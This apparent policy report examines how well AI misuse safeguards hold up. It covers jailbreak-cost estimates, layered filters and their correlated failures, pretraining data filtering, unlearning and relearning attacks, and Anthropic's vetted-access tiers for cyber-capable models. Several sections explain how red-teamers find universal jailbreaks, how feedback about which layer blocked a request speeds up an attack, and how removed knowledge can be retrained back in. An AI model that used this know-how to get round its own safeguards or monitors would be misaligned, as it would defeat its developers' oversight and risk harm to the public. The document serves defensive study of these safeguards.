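The later model in the top row took about 40 times as long to break. A publicly known weakness was enough to break the earlier model, while the later one required a new and complex attack. The institute expects a novice would take far longer. Even so, by December 2025 its experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested.

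Progress came mainly from companies' investment in safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, differences in models' general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in their robustness. Davies calls time a rough measure and notes that the institute's attackers have become more sophisticated as defences improved. The times for newer models may therefore understate how much stronger the defences have become.

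### GPT-5.6 before launch, and GPT-6 Astra

The institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before OpenAI released it in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks worked on long agentic tasks in which the model found vulnerabilities and developed exploits for them. OpenAI worked to fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

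OpenAI had also run automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics chip. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. OpenAI tried the best jailbreak from these searches on CyberGym, a set of tasks about software vulnerabilities:

- With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak.
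- With the initial safeguards running, the attack succeeded on 10.0%.
- After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it succeeded on none.

The final zero is for one known attack that OpenAI had just defended against. The 83.0% matters more for judging future attacks, because it shows that a jailbreak can work without making the model noticeably less capable. Some older jailbreaks did reduce capability, which gave defenders a little extra protection.

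The institute's testers could read OpenAI's exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model that checks suspicious conversations, and they saw the classifiers' decisions immediately. An equally skilled attacker without this access would probably take longer to break the safeguards.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of attacks designed to break earlier GPT models, which OpenAI ran with the outside filters switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the severe biology attacks, and Astra refused 98.2%. On the cyber attacks, Sol refused 59.0% and Astra 91.5%. The comparison favours Astra because nobody designed these attacks for it. But half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply memorised the attacks.

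Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that got forbidden help from Astra without making the model less capable. OpenAI itself did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, and then added protections against them. The card reports no jailbreak test by the institute, so Astra's results are not directly comparable with those for GPT-5.6.

Astra's safeguards also seem to block more harmless requests from biologists. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found that the safeguarded model answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2%.

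### Putting a price on a jailbreak

An attack success rate depends on which attacks the tester chose. The price of a successful attack is easier to compare with attackers' resources, and it includes the money spent on failed attempts.

The averages of $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's total spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so FAR.AI also estimated what a careful attacker would spend on finding it. This attacker tries a combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise uses 103 requests in total to confirm that it is reliable. Leaving aside a correction for similar jailbreaks, the expected cost is

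cost = *c* × (8 + 95*s*) × *m*

Here *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of combinations that pass the quick check, and *m* is the number of combinations the attacker tries before confirming a universal jailbreak. If an attempt costs 20 cents, 10% of combinations pass the check, and the attacker tries 50, the cost is $175. Testing all 50 on 103 requests each would cost $1,030.

The correction raises the estimate when the successful jailbreaks are variations on one idea. Ten such variations exploit a single weakness, and an attacker is less likely to find that weakness than to find at least one of ten separate ones.

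By these estimates, a universal jailbreak in the four domains other than biology cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Where random search had found nothing, FAR.AI put the cost above $14,200. It gives this figure for Claude Fable 5 in every domain and for Grok 4.5 in biology, although the two models are priced differently. The figure is therefore better read as the limit of what the test could measure than as an estimate for a particular model.

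A price of $14,200 would deter a curious teenager but not a government or an organised criminal group. The estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they exclude the time and skill needed to build it. They also exclude the chance that the provider bans the attacker, which would raise the cost, and the chance that someone publishes a working jailbreak, which would reduce the cost for everyone else to almost nothing.

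The price of a jailbreak also does not measure how much damage it could do. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. Anthropic has drafted a separate scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could help a developer tell a cheap jailbreak that yields little from an expensive one that could contribute to a catastrophe.

### Why the weakest provider matters most

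An attacker who can use any of several equally capable models will pay only the lowest price among them:

attacker's cost = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₖ)

FAR.AI estimated that breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards for chemistry cost about $102. If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to break, an attacker who could get the same help from Grok would still pay $102. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model".

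The argument is strongest for help that all the models can give. If only the most capable model can help with a particular attack, the cost of getting that help depends on its safeguards, however easy the others are to break. Other developers eventually catch up, and some may publish their models' weights. The UK AI Security Institute therefore describes strong safeguards on the best models as a way to gain time, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". People can use this time to strengthen defences with the new capability before it becomes cheap to misuse.

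FAR.AI responded to the gap between providers with a Minimal Standard. To meet version 1.0, a developer needs reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that prevent any known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard covers only attacks fixed in advance, so meeting it doesn't prove that a model is secure. A developer that fails it, however, has not adopted defences that other companies already use and have described publicly.

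FAR.AI recommends adding separate checks on the model's input, reasoning, internal activations and output. The results for Grok 4.5 show why each domain needs its own test. The expert found no universal biology jailbreak for it, compared with ten for Grok 4.3, but found at least as many as for Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

### How much protection another layer adds

The recommendation to add checks rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that a harmful request must get past three layers (say, the model's refusals, an input filter and an output filter) and that each lets through 5% of attempts. If they fail independently, the chance of getting past all three is

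0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 1 in 8,000. An attacker who learns nothing from failure would need 8,000 attempts on average.

An attacker who can tell which layer blocked an attempt may need far fewer. It takes 20 tries on average to find something that gets past the first layer. The attacker can keep that part, vary the rest for another 20 tries to pass the second layer, and do the same for the third. The total is 60 tries. In general, if each of *k* layers lets through a fraction *p* of attempts, the attacker needs

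- (1/*p*)ᵏ tries on average without feedback
- *k*/*p* tries on average when solving the layers one at a time

Adding a fourth layer raises the number from 8,000 to 160,000 in the first calculation but only from 60 to 80 in the second.

The shorter route works only if a solution for one layer still works after the changes needed to pass the next. In practice it may not, because a disguise that fools the input filter could also confuse the model. Most real attacks probably take between 60 and 8,000 tries.

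The calculation suggests that providers should hide which layer blocked a request. The institute's testers could see this for GPT-5.6, which probably helped them find jailbreaks within hours. Jordan's tests of commercial models showed that ordinary users can sometimes tell a refusal from a filter's block too. Hiding the layer slows the attacker's search, but it also leaves honest users unsure why the model didn't answer.

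Even the shorter search would produce about 59 blocks, enough for account monitoring to notice if they all came from one account.

### When the layers fail together

The figure of 1 in 8,000 depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose instead that one attempt in 100 uses a disguise that fools all three, perhaps because none of the layers' training data included anything like it. Each layer can still let through 5% of attempts overall if it passes about 4% of the others. The chance of getting past all three becomes

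0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404³ ≈ 0.0101

or about 1 in 99. The shared weakness makes the system some 80 times easier to get through, although each layer looks as strong as before when tested alone.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that real layers do share weaknesses. The company tested its monitoring system on difficult examples of high-risk conversations and reported how many the system caught from the prompt, from the answer and overall. The table shows how many it missed, on the assumption that the overall figure counts a conversation as caught if either check flagged it.

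| Domain | Missed from the prompt | Missed from the answer | Expected to escape both if independent | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

In both domains, about four times as many conversations got past both checks as would have if the checks were independent. For cybersecurity, the prompt check added almost nothing, because it also missed 96% of the conversations that the answer check missed. One likely reason is that both checks use the same kind of monitor and the same definition of what is dangerous.

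OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. Cunningham and colleagues found that activation probes and text classifiers make different mistakes, which also supports using different kinds of layer. But separate training can't remove every shared weakness. A way to cause harm that nobody at a company has thought of will probably be missing from the training data for every layer.

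Layers can also be much weaker under attack than in ordinary tests. GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe responses to 94.3% of requests in OpenAI's standard test of severe biology requests, but refused only 10.3% of the severe biology attacks in the later test with Astra. Judging by the standard test, the model's refusals would let through about 6% of attempts, but they let through about 90% of those attacks. If the other two layers still let through 5% each, replacing 5% with 90% for the first layer raises the chance of an attempt getting through all three from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 440. The figures in such an estimate need to come from attacks on the complete system.

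### From the cost of a jailbreak to a claim about risk

A developer still has to decide whether a model that takes seven hours to jailbreak is safe enough to release. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could write a safety case for an AI assistant. Red-teamers attack the safeguards, and the developer estimates the effort needed to evade them. The developer enters this estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the assistant would increase the harm people cause once the safeguards have discouraged some of them. Red-teaming continues after release, so the risk estimate changes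 when someone finds an easier attack.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that *N* people a year would attempt a certain kind of attack, that a fraction *f* of them would put in the effort needed to jailbreak the assistant, and that its help raises their chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The number of additional successful attacks per year is

*N* × *f* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

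If *N* is 1,000 and the assistant raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, a model without safeguards (*f* = 1) would cause nine additional successful attacks a year. If a seven-hour jailbreak discourages 90% of the attackers, the number falls to 0.9. A developer with a limit of 0.1 additional attacks a year would need safeguards that discourage almost 99% of attackers.

The same calculation shows why fast repairs matter. If someone publishes a working jailbreak and everyone who wants it can use it for five days, the expected number of attacks rises by 9 × 5/365, or about 0.12. That increase alone would exceed the developer's limit for the year.

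Red-teaming can provide evidence about the effort needed for a jailbreak, but the other numbers are much harder to estimate. Few people have tried to carry out a biological attack, so there is little data on how many would try, how easily they would give up and how often they would succeed. If the estimate of *N* is off by a factor of ten, so is the estimated risk, however carefully the developer tested the safeguards.

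The choice of *p*₀ also matters when other companies' models are easy to break. If an attacker could already get the same help from a competitor's model, *p*₀ is nearly as high as *p*₁, and a developer could argue that its own weak safeguards add almost no risk. Two companies could each make this argument about the other, and both safety cases would look sound even though the attacker could get help from either model. A regulator would therefore need to consider what would happen if both companies improved their safeguards, which neither safety case would cover.

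## The Deep Ignorance experiment and models trained without dangerous knowledge

Refusals and filters are meant to stop a model from sharing dangerous knowledge, while capability removal is meant to leave the model without it. In a safety case, capability removal reduces how useful the model's help is to attackers, whereas refusals and filters reduce the number of attackers who get help. Capability removal also works the same way for every kind of input, because a fact that is missing from the weights can't be extracted with text, images or audio, or by stealing the weights.

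The most direct method is pretraining data filtering, or deleting dangerous documents before the model learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this method for knowledge related to biological weapons. The research came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute.

### How the filter worked

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover subjects close to bioweapons, such as dual-use virology, but the answers are harmless in themselves. The filter had two stages:

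1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on these subjects, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A program then searched every training document and accepted those with fewer than two of the terms. This cleared 91.58% of about 410 million documents.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and deleted those it judged likely to contain the unwanted knowledge.

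The "strong" version skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist caught. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final phase that contained more science. The "weak" version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of documents there. Using both the blocklist and the classifier throughout would have added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

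The blocklist takes little compute but is imprecise. On a labelled test set, it caught 98% of the sensitive documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share would be higher on ordinary web text, where sensitive documents are rarer.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They replaced the deleted text so that every model was trained on the same amount of data.

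| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, choices shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on WMDP-Bio. When O'Brien and colleagues hid the choices and checked which of the four answers each model rated most probable, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. With the choices shown, filtering removed only about half of the original model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, even though the researchers had already dropped 405 questions that three other models answered correctly from the answer choices alone.

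Filtering caused almost no measurable loss of general ability. But these models were weak even for 2025. The unfiltered model scored 45% on MMLU, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much filtering would reduce a leading model's ability in advanced biology.

### Retraining a filtered model

Someone with a model's weights can try to teach it what was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on 24,453 papers about the sensitive subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

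One of those methods was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes harmful material. The protection wore off quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same text did not affect their scores.

The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that is roughly $100, so the price of computing would be little obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not much. They think collecting good training material would be harder, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Material is easier to collect when the knowledge is already in the scientific literature, which is where their own attack data came from.

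They also tested an attack that resembles an optimised picture or sound, in which the attacker directly changes vectors at several depths inside the network. The attack failed when the answer choices were hidden but was surprisingly effective when they were shown. The researchers suspect that it led the model to exploit the multiple-choice format, because real knowledge should have helped in both tests.

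### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering a model's training data can't stop the model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert alone but trivial with the abstract of a particular paper. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models did well.

Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection across the attacks, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

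O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is fair for their models, which could do little more than pick out an answer. It is less convincing for a model that can explain a difficult paper to a novice, combine it with other papers and find the mistake in a failed experiment.

### Why unlearning tends to hide knowledge

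Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model. It takes far less compute than filtering, which requires training from scratch. One method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Another, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations towards a random direction whenever it processes such text. Either method can greatly reduce a model's score on tests of the targeted subject.

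Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether the knowledge has really gone:

1. Choose facts that give no clues to one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining can't teach the model the facts in the last step. If it answers those correctly, the information must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger measured

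recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after retraining)

with both accuracies taken on the held-out facts. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method they tested, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. Retraining on 628 examples had been enough to bring back most of the rest.

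Other relearning tests had similar results. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), researchers made a model forget the name "Hermione Granger", then retrained it on text about other Harry Potter characters that never mentioned her. The model could produce her name again. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) started with models that scored 0% on a set of forgotten facts and retrained them on a tenth of the set. In the worst case, accuracy on the other facts rose above 60%.

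Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) help explain why in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model that had learned English and Korean to copy the outputs of a model that had seen only English. The two models' outputs became almost indistinguishable, yet the first model relearned Korean much faster. The training had changed what it wrote but left much of its knowledge of Korean in the weights. Refusal training likewise leaves much of a model's dangerous knowledge in place.

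### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee and colleagues also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model's outputs, a method called distillation. The new model relearned Korean about as slowly as the model it copied. Distillation seems to pass on the visible behaviour without the hidden knowledge.

A developer can therefore unlearn first and distil afterwards. Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version that only partly damages the unlearned model before repairing it:

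*θ*(damaged) = (1 − *α*) *θ*(unlearned) + *αβN*

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *N* is random noise, *β* sets its size, and *α* sets how much of the original model to discard, from none at *α* = 0 to all of it at *α* = 1, where only noise is left. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one. Higher values of *α* slowed relearning but increased the compute needed for the repair.

At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking every document. But these results come from small models and artificial tasks, such as removing a model's knowledge of Korean or its ability to multiply and divide.

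The test on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, was less impressive. The method slowed the relearning of both biology and cybersecurity questions, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model with too little text, equal to 0.015% of its original training data. Many developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models, and adding the unlearning step would take them little extra work.

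### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

In ordinary training, every document can change every weight, so dangerous knowledge ends up mixed with everything else. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed controlling which weights each document can change. The developer reserves a small part of the network for dangerous material and deletes that part after training.

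Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method. During training, they treated three groups of text differently:

- Text labelled dangerous changes only the reserved weights.
- Some of the text labelled safe passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole network in the usual way.

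The main advantage of gradient routing over filtering is that labelling mistakes do less harm. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it as usual. With gradient routing, the reserved weights already specialise in that subject, so they absorb most of what the missed document teaches. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as it would have learned from ordinary training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

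They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed biology. The table shows how much fine-tuning each version needed to match an unfiltered model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
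| Deleting the reserved weights | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Relearning it after gradient routing therefore took about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training contained, which suggests that the knowledge was mostly gone. Gradient routing was as hard to reverse as the broader filter and preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry, but it needed about 5–6% more training computation to reach the same general ability.

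Work in 2026 has extended both approaches. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of the network into "experts" and use only a few for each token, by directing hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can remove. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining, repeatedly pushing the model to predict medical text badly while it learned everything else. Raising a one-billion-parameter model's medical knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model then took over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after filtering alone. Gradient ascent on a finished model is easy to undo, so this resistance to fine-tuning appears to depend more on applying the technique during pretraining than on the technique itself.

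### Whether developers filter, and whether it works in large models

Most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). The documentation for OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), describes filtering harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing sexual content and unnecessary personal data, among other material, and leaves filters for specific harms to future models.

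Outsiders can rarely judge how thorough this filtering is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computation the filtering used. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that companies keep the details of pretraining private because of competition and copyright risks.

Anthropic is an exception. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported that filtering lowered a medium-sized model's accuracy on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. But even the unfiltered score shows very little knowledge of the subject, so the result is weak evidence of how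 filtering would affect a leading model.

Anthropic later decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. It found that removing only directly relevant text had fairly small effects, and it expected that removing enough to make a model truly unhelpful would also remove much ordinary biology and chemistry. It preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, which are easier to update. Anthropic has not published measurements from this work, so outsiders can't tell whether a better filter would have changed the decision.

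The best public evidence on scale is more encouraging. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting individual tokens, which can take one medical phrase out of an otherwise harmless article. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, they calculated that an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

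Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model trained without data on a subject could still learn to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. To learn this, the model apparently needed only to recognise the subject as unfamiliar.

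The results on retraining are less reassuring. Larger models needed less fine-tuning data, relative to their pretraining, to recover the missing knowledge. Both filtering and unlearning weakened as models grew, but unlearning weakened faster. None of these experiments used a model close to the size of today's leading ones, so extending the trend from 1.8 billion parameters to that size is a guess.

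### Inferring or looking up what is missing

A capable model might infer a deleted fact from the remaining text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found signs of this in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences after its developers had filtered out dangerous material. The researchers used 37 examples to train a simple probe on Evo 2's activations to predict how deadly different influenza viruses are. The probe did 77% better than the same kind of probe on a general-purpose language model. Further training Evo 2 on influenza sequences improved the result by only about 5%, so most of the useful information was already in the model.

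Predicting a measurement from a genome is different from reconstructing a laboratory method from general textbooks. *Open Technical Problems* still lists as an open question whether models can in practice develop dangerous abilities from data that a filter has approved. Leading models in 2026 reason far better than any model in the filtering experiments, so those experiments may underestimate this risk.

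Search is a more immediate problem because an agent with a search tool can put the missing paper into its own prompt, and the filtered models did well when the information was in the prompt. A provider can restrict searches or monitor answers, but someone running an open-weight model privately can connect it to any source. Against that person, filtering mainly protects knowledge that is hard to find or hard to use once found.

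### Why biology suits filtering better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but works poorly for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without special knowledge. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

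Much of dangerous biology consists of such facts. A model can't deduce the result of an unusual virology experiment from general reasoning, because somebody had to do the experiment. *BioTIER* (2026) proposes that developers leave a narrow set of the highest-risk topics out of training data, which it describes as a minute proportion of biomedical knowledge. Anthropic's experience suggests that such a short list may not be enough, because a model can do a lot with the surrounding biology. The public experiments don't show how far beyond the list developers would have to extend the exclusion before a strong model stops being useful to an attacker.

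Hacking depends much more on general skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand what the code does, and it needs the same ability to write and repair code. Deleting every guide to breaking into computers from the training data would leave that ability intact, and an agent could fill many of the gaps in its knowledge by running a program and seeing what happens. Removing enough programming text to prevent this would ruin the model for programming, one of its main uses.

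The evidence on cyber capability is also limited. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to remove this capability, and they used documents about offensive cybersecurity as examples of text their biology filter should keep. Lee and colleagues slowed the relearning of cybersecurity questions, but answering multiple-choice questions is very different from breaking into a network. No one has yet demonstrated a comparable safeguard in the weights for open-weight models that are already close to the best closed models at hacking.

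### Researchers who need the missing knowledge

The strongest objection to capability removal is that it also takes the knowledge away from people who would use it well. A developer can exempt a vaccine researcher from a model's refusals or output filters, but a model that never learned virology can't help that researcher with it. The loss grows with every subject the developer adds to the training-data filter to make it harder to evade.

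A developer can address this by keeping two models, a filtered one for almost everyone and a full one for approved biologists, who would go through the kind of vetting that some companies already require for their most capable models. Gradient routing makes this possible with little extra training, because a single run produces the full model and deleting the reserved weights produces the safe one. With ordinary filtering, the developer could create the full model by training the filtered one further on the deleted documents, but Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a subject afterwards may not work as well as including it from the start.

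O'Brien and colleagues suggest a third arrangement that takes advantage of their main limitation, which is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. A provider could connect the model to a database of sensitive papers only when a trusted user is logged in. The knowledge would stay outside the weights, and the provider could withdraw access at any time.

None of these arrangements helps a researcher who needs to run the full model privately, because anyone who obtained a copy would have the dangerous knowledge too. People can also retrain filtered open-weight models to add the missing knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for shared pretraining filters, ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open models, and tests to check that nobody can easily train it back in.

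## Claude Mythos Preview and access limited to vetted users

A developer that can't remove hacking skill from a model without ruining it for programming can still limit who uses it. Anthropic took this approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing programs, called exploits, that take advantage of them.

### From fifty organisations to a general release

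Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) opened Claude Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to search their own systems and open-source code for weaknesses, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. Anthropic didn't plan to release the model to everyone because it still had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this a "differential access program", meant to let defenders repair software before attackers get a similar model.

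On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more members were joining from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. A week later the company released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had the cyber safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing members could use it.

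According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards use classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil Claude into a competing model. When a classifier triggers, the system passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 rather than simply refusing, and tells the user.

This makes each false positive less costly. If a fraction *F* of harmless requests trigger the classifiers, and the weaker model's answer is worth a fraction *v* of the stronger model's, the average loss per harmless request is

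*F* × (1 − *v*)

With an outright refusal, *v* is zero. If an answer from Opus 4.8 is worth 80% of one from Fable 5, Anthropic can tolerate five times as many false positives than with refusals for the same loss. A malicious user whose request triggers the classifiers can still get whatever Opus 4.8 would provide, so the arrangement withholds only the additional help Fable 5 would have given.

At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any such switch. But it had arranged for most biology and chemistry requests to go to Opus 4.8, so users in those fields could be switched far more often than average. If biologists made up 2% of users and lost Fable 5 in every session, the overall figure could still be below 5%.

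The US government learned that Amazon researchers had got round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and three days after the launch it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. In June, Anthropic had not checked its users' nationalities and had no reliable way to do so in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A provider can enforce an access rule only if it has already checked the facts the rule depends on. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an extra classifier, which also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

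### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Keeping a model from the public achieves little if public models can do the same things. Two days after Fable 5's release, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had put the two models level, partly because testers used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because several tests were too easy to show a difference.

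Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted far more serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations after the model's release, but Glasswing had also paid for far more searching. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

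The restriction therefore mainly withheld the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Attackers need that ability, but defenders can often repair a flaw without it. Lacking it still hurts defenders somewhat, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real and saves them from investigating false alarms.

### What a person's identity adds to a request

An engineer who runs a web server and a criminal who wants to break into it could send the same message, asking whether a flaw in the server would let an outsider take control. A provider may be able to tell them apart by finding out who is asking.

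The odds that a user is malicious, after the provider has seen both the request and the result of vetting, are roughly

odds before × [P(request | malicious) / P(request | honest)] × [P(pass | malicious) / P(pass | honest)]

where "pass" means passing the vetting. If both groups send the request equally often, the first ratio is 1 and the text adds no information. Take the earlier example in which five of 1,000 people mean harm, and suppose that vetting approves 90% of honest applicants and 2% of malicious ones. The second ratio is then 0.02 / 0.90, or about 0.022, and the share of malicious people among approved users falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 9,000.

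That is a 45-fold improvement, and it limits how much the provider can safely unlock. If a malicious user would do 45 times as much damage with the unlocked model, the expected damage per user is the same as it was before vetting. The vetting also turns away about 100 honest people.

Real vetting may do better than this, because some criminals won't apply if they have to show a passport and leave a record of what they asked. It may also do worse, because the criminals who still apply are likely to be the ones with convincing documents.

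A security researcher wrote in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) that Anthropic's safeguards blocked their work in the morning, and that the company approved the researcher that afternoon, after verification.

### How Anthropic vets applicants

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the highest. These are the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

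| Tier | Who may apply | Examples of work unlocked | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently slower |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

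All three tiers include the Mythos models. Nobody needs approval for ordinary tasks such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws.

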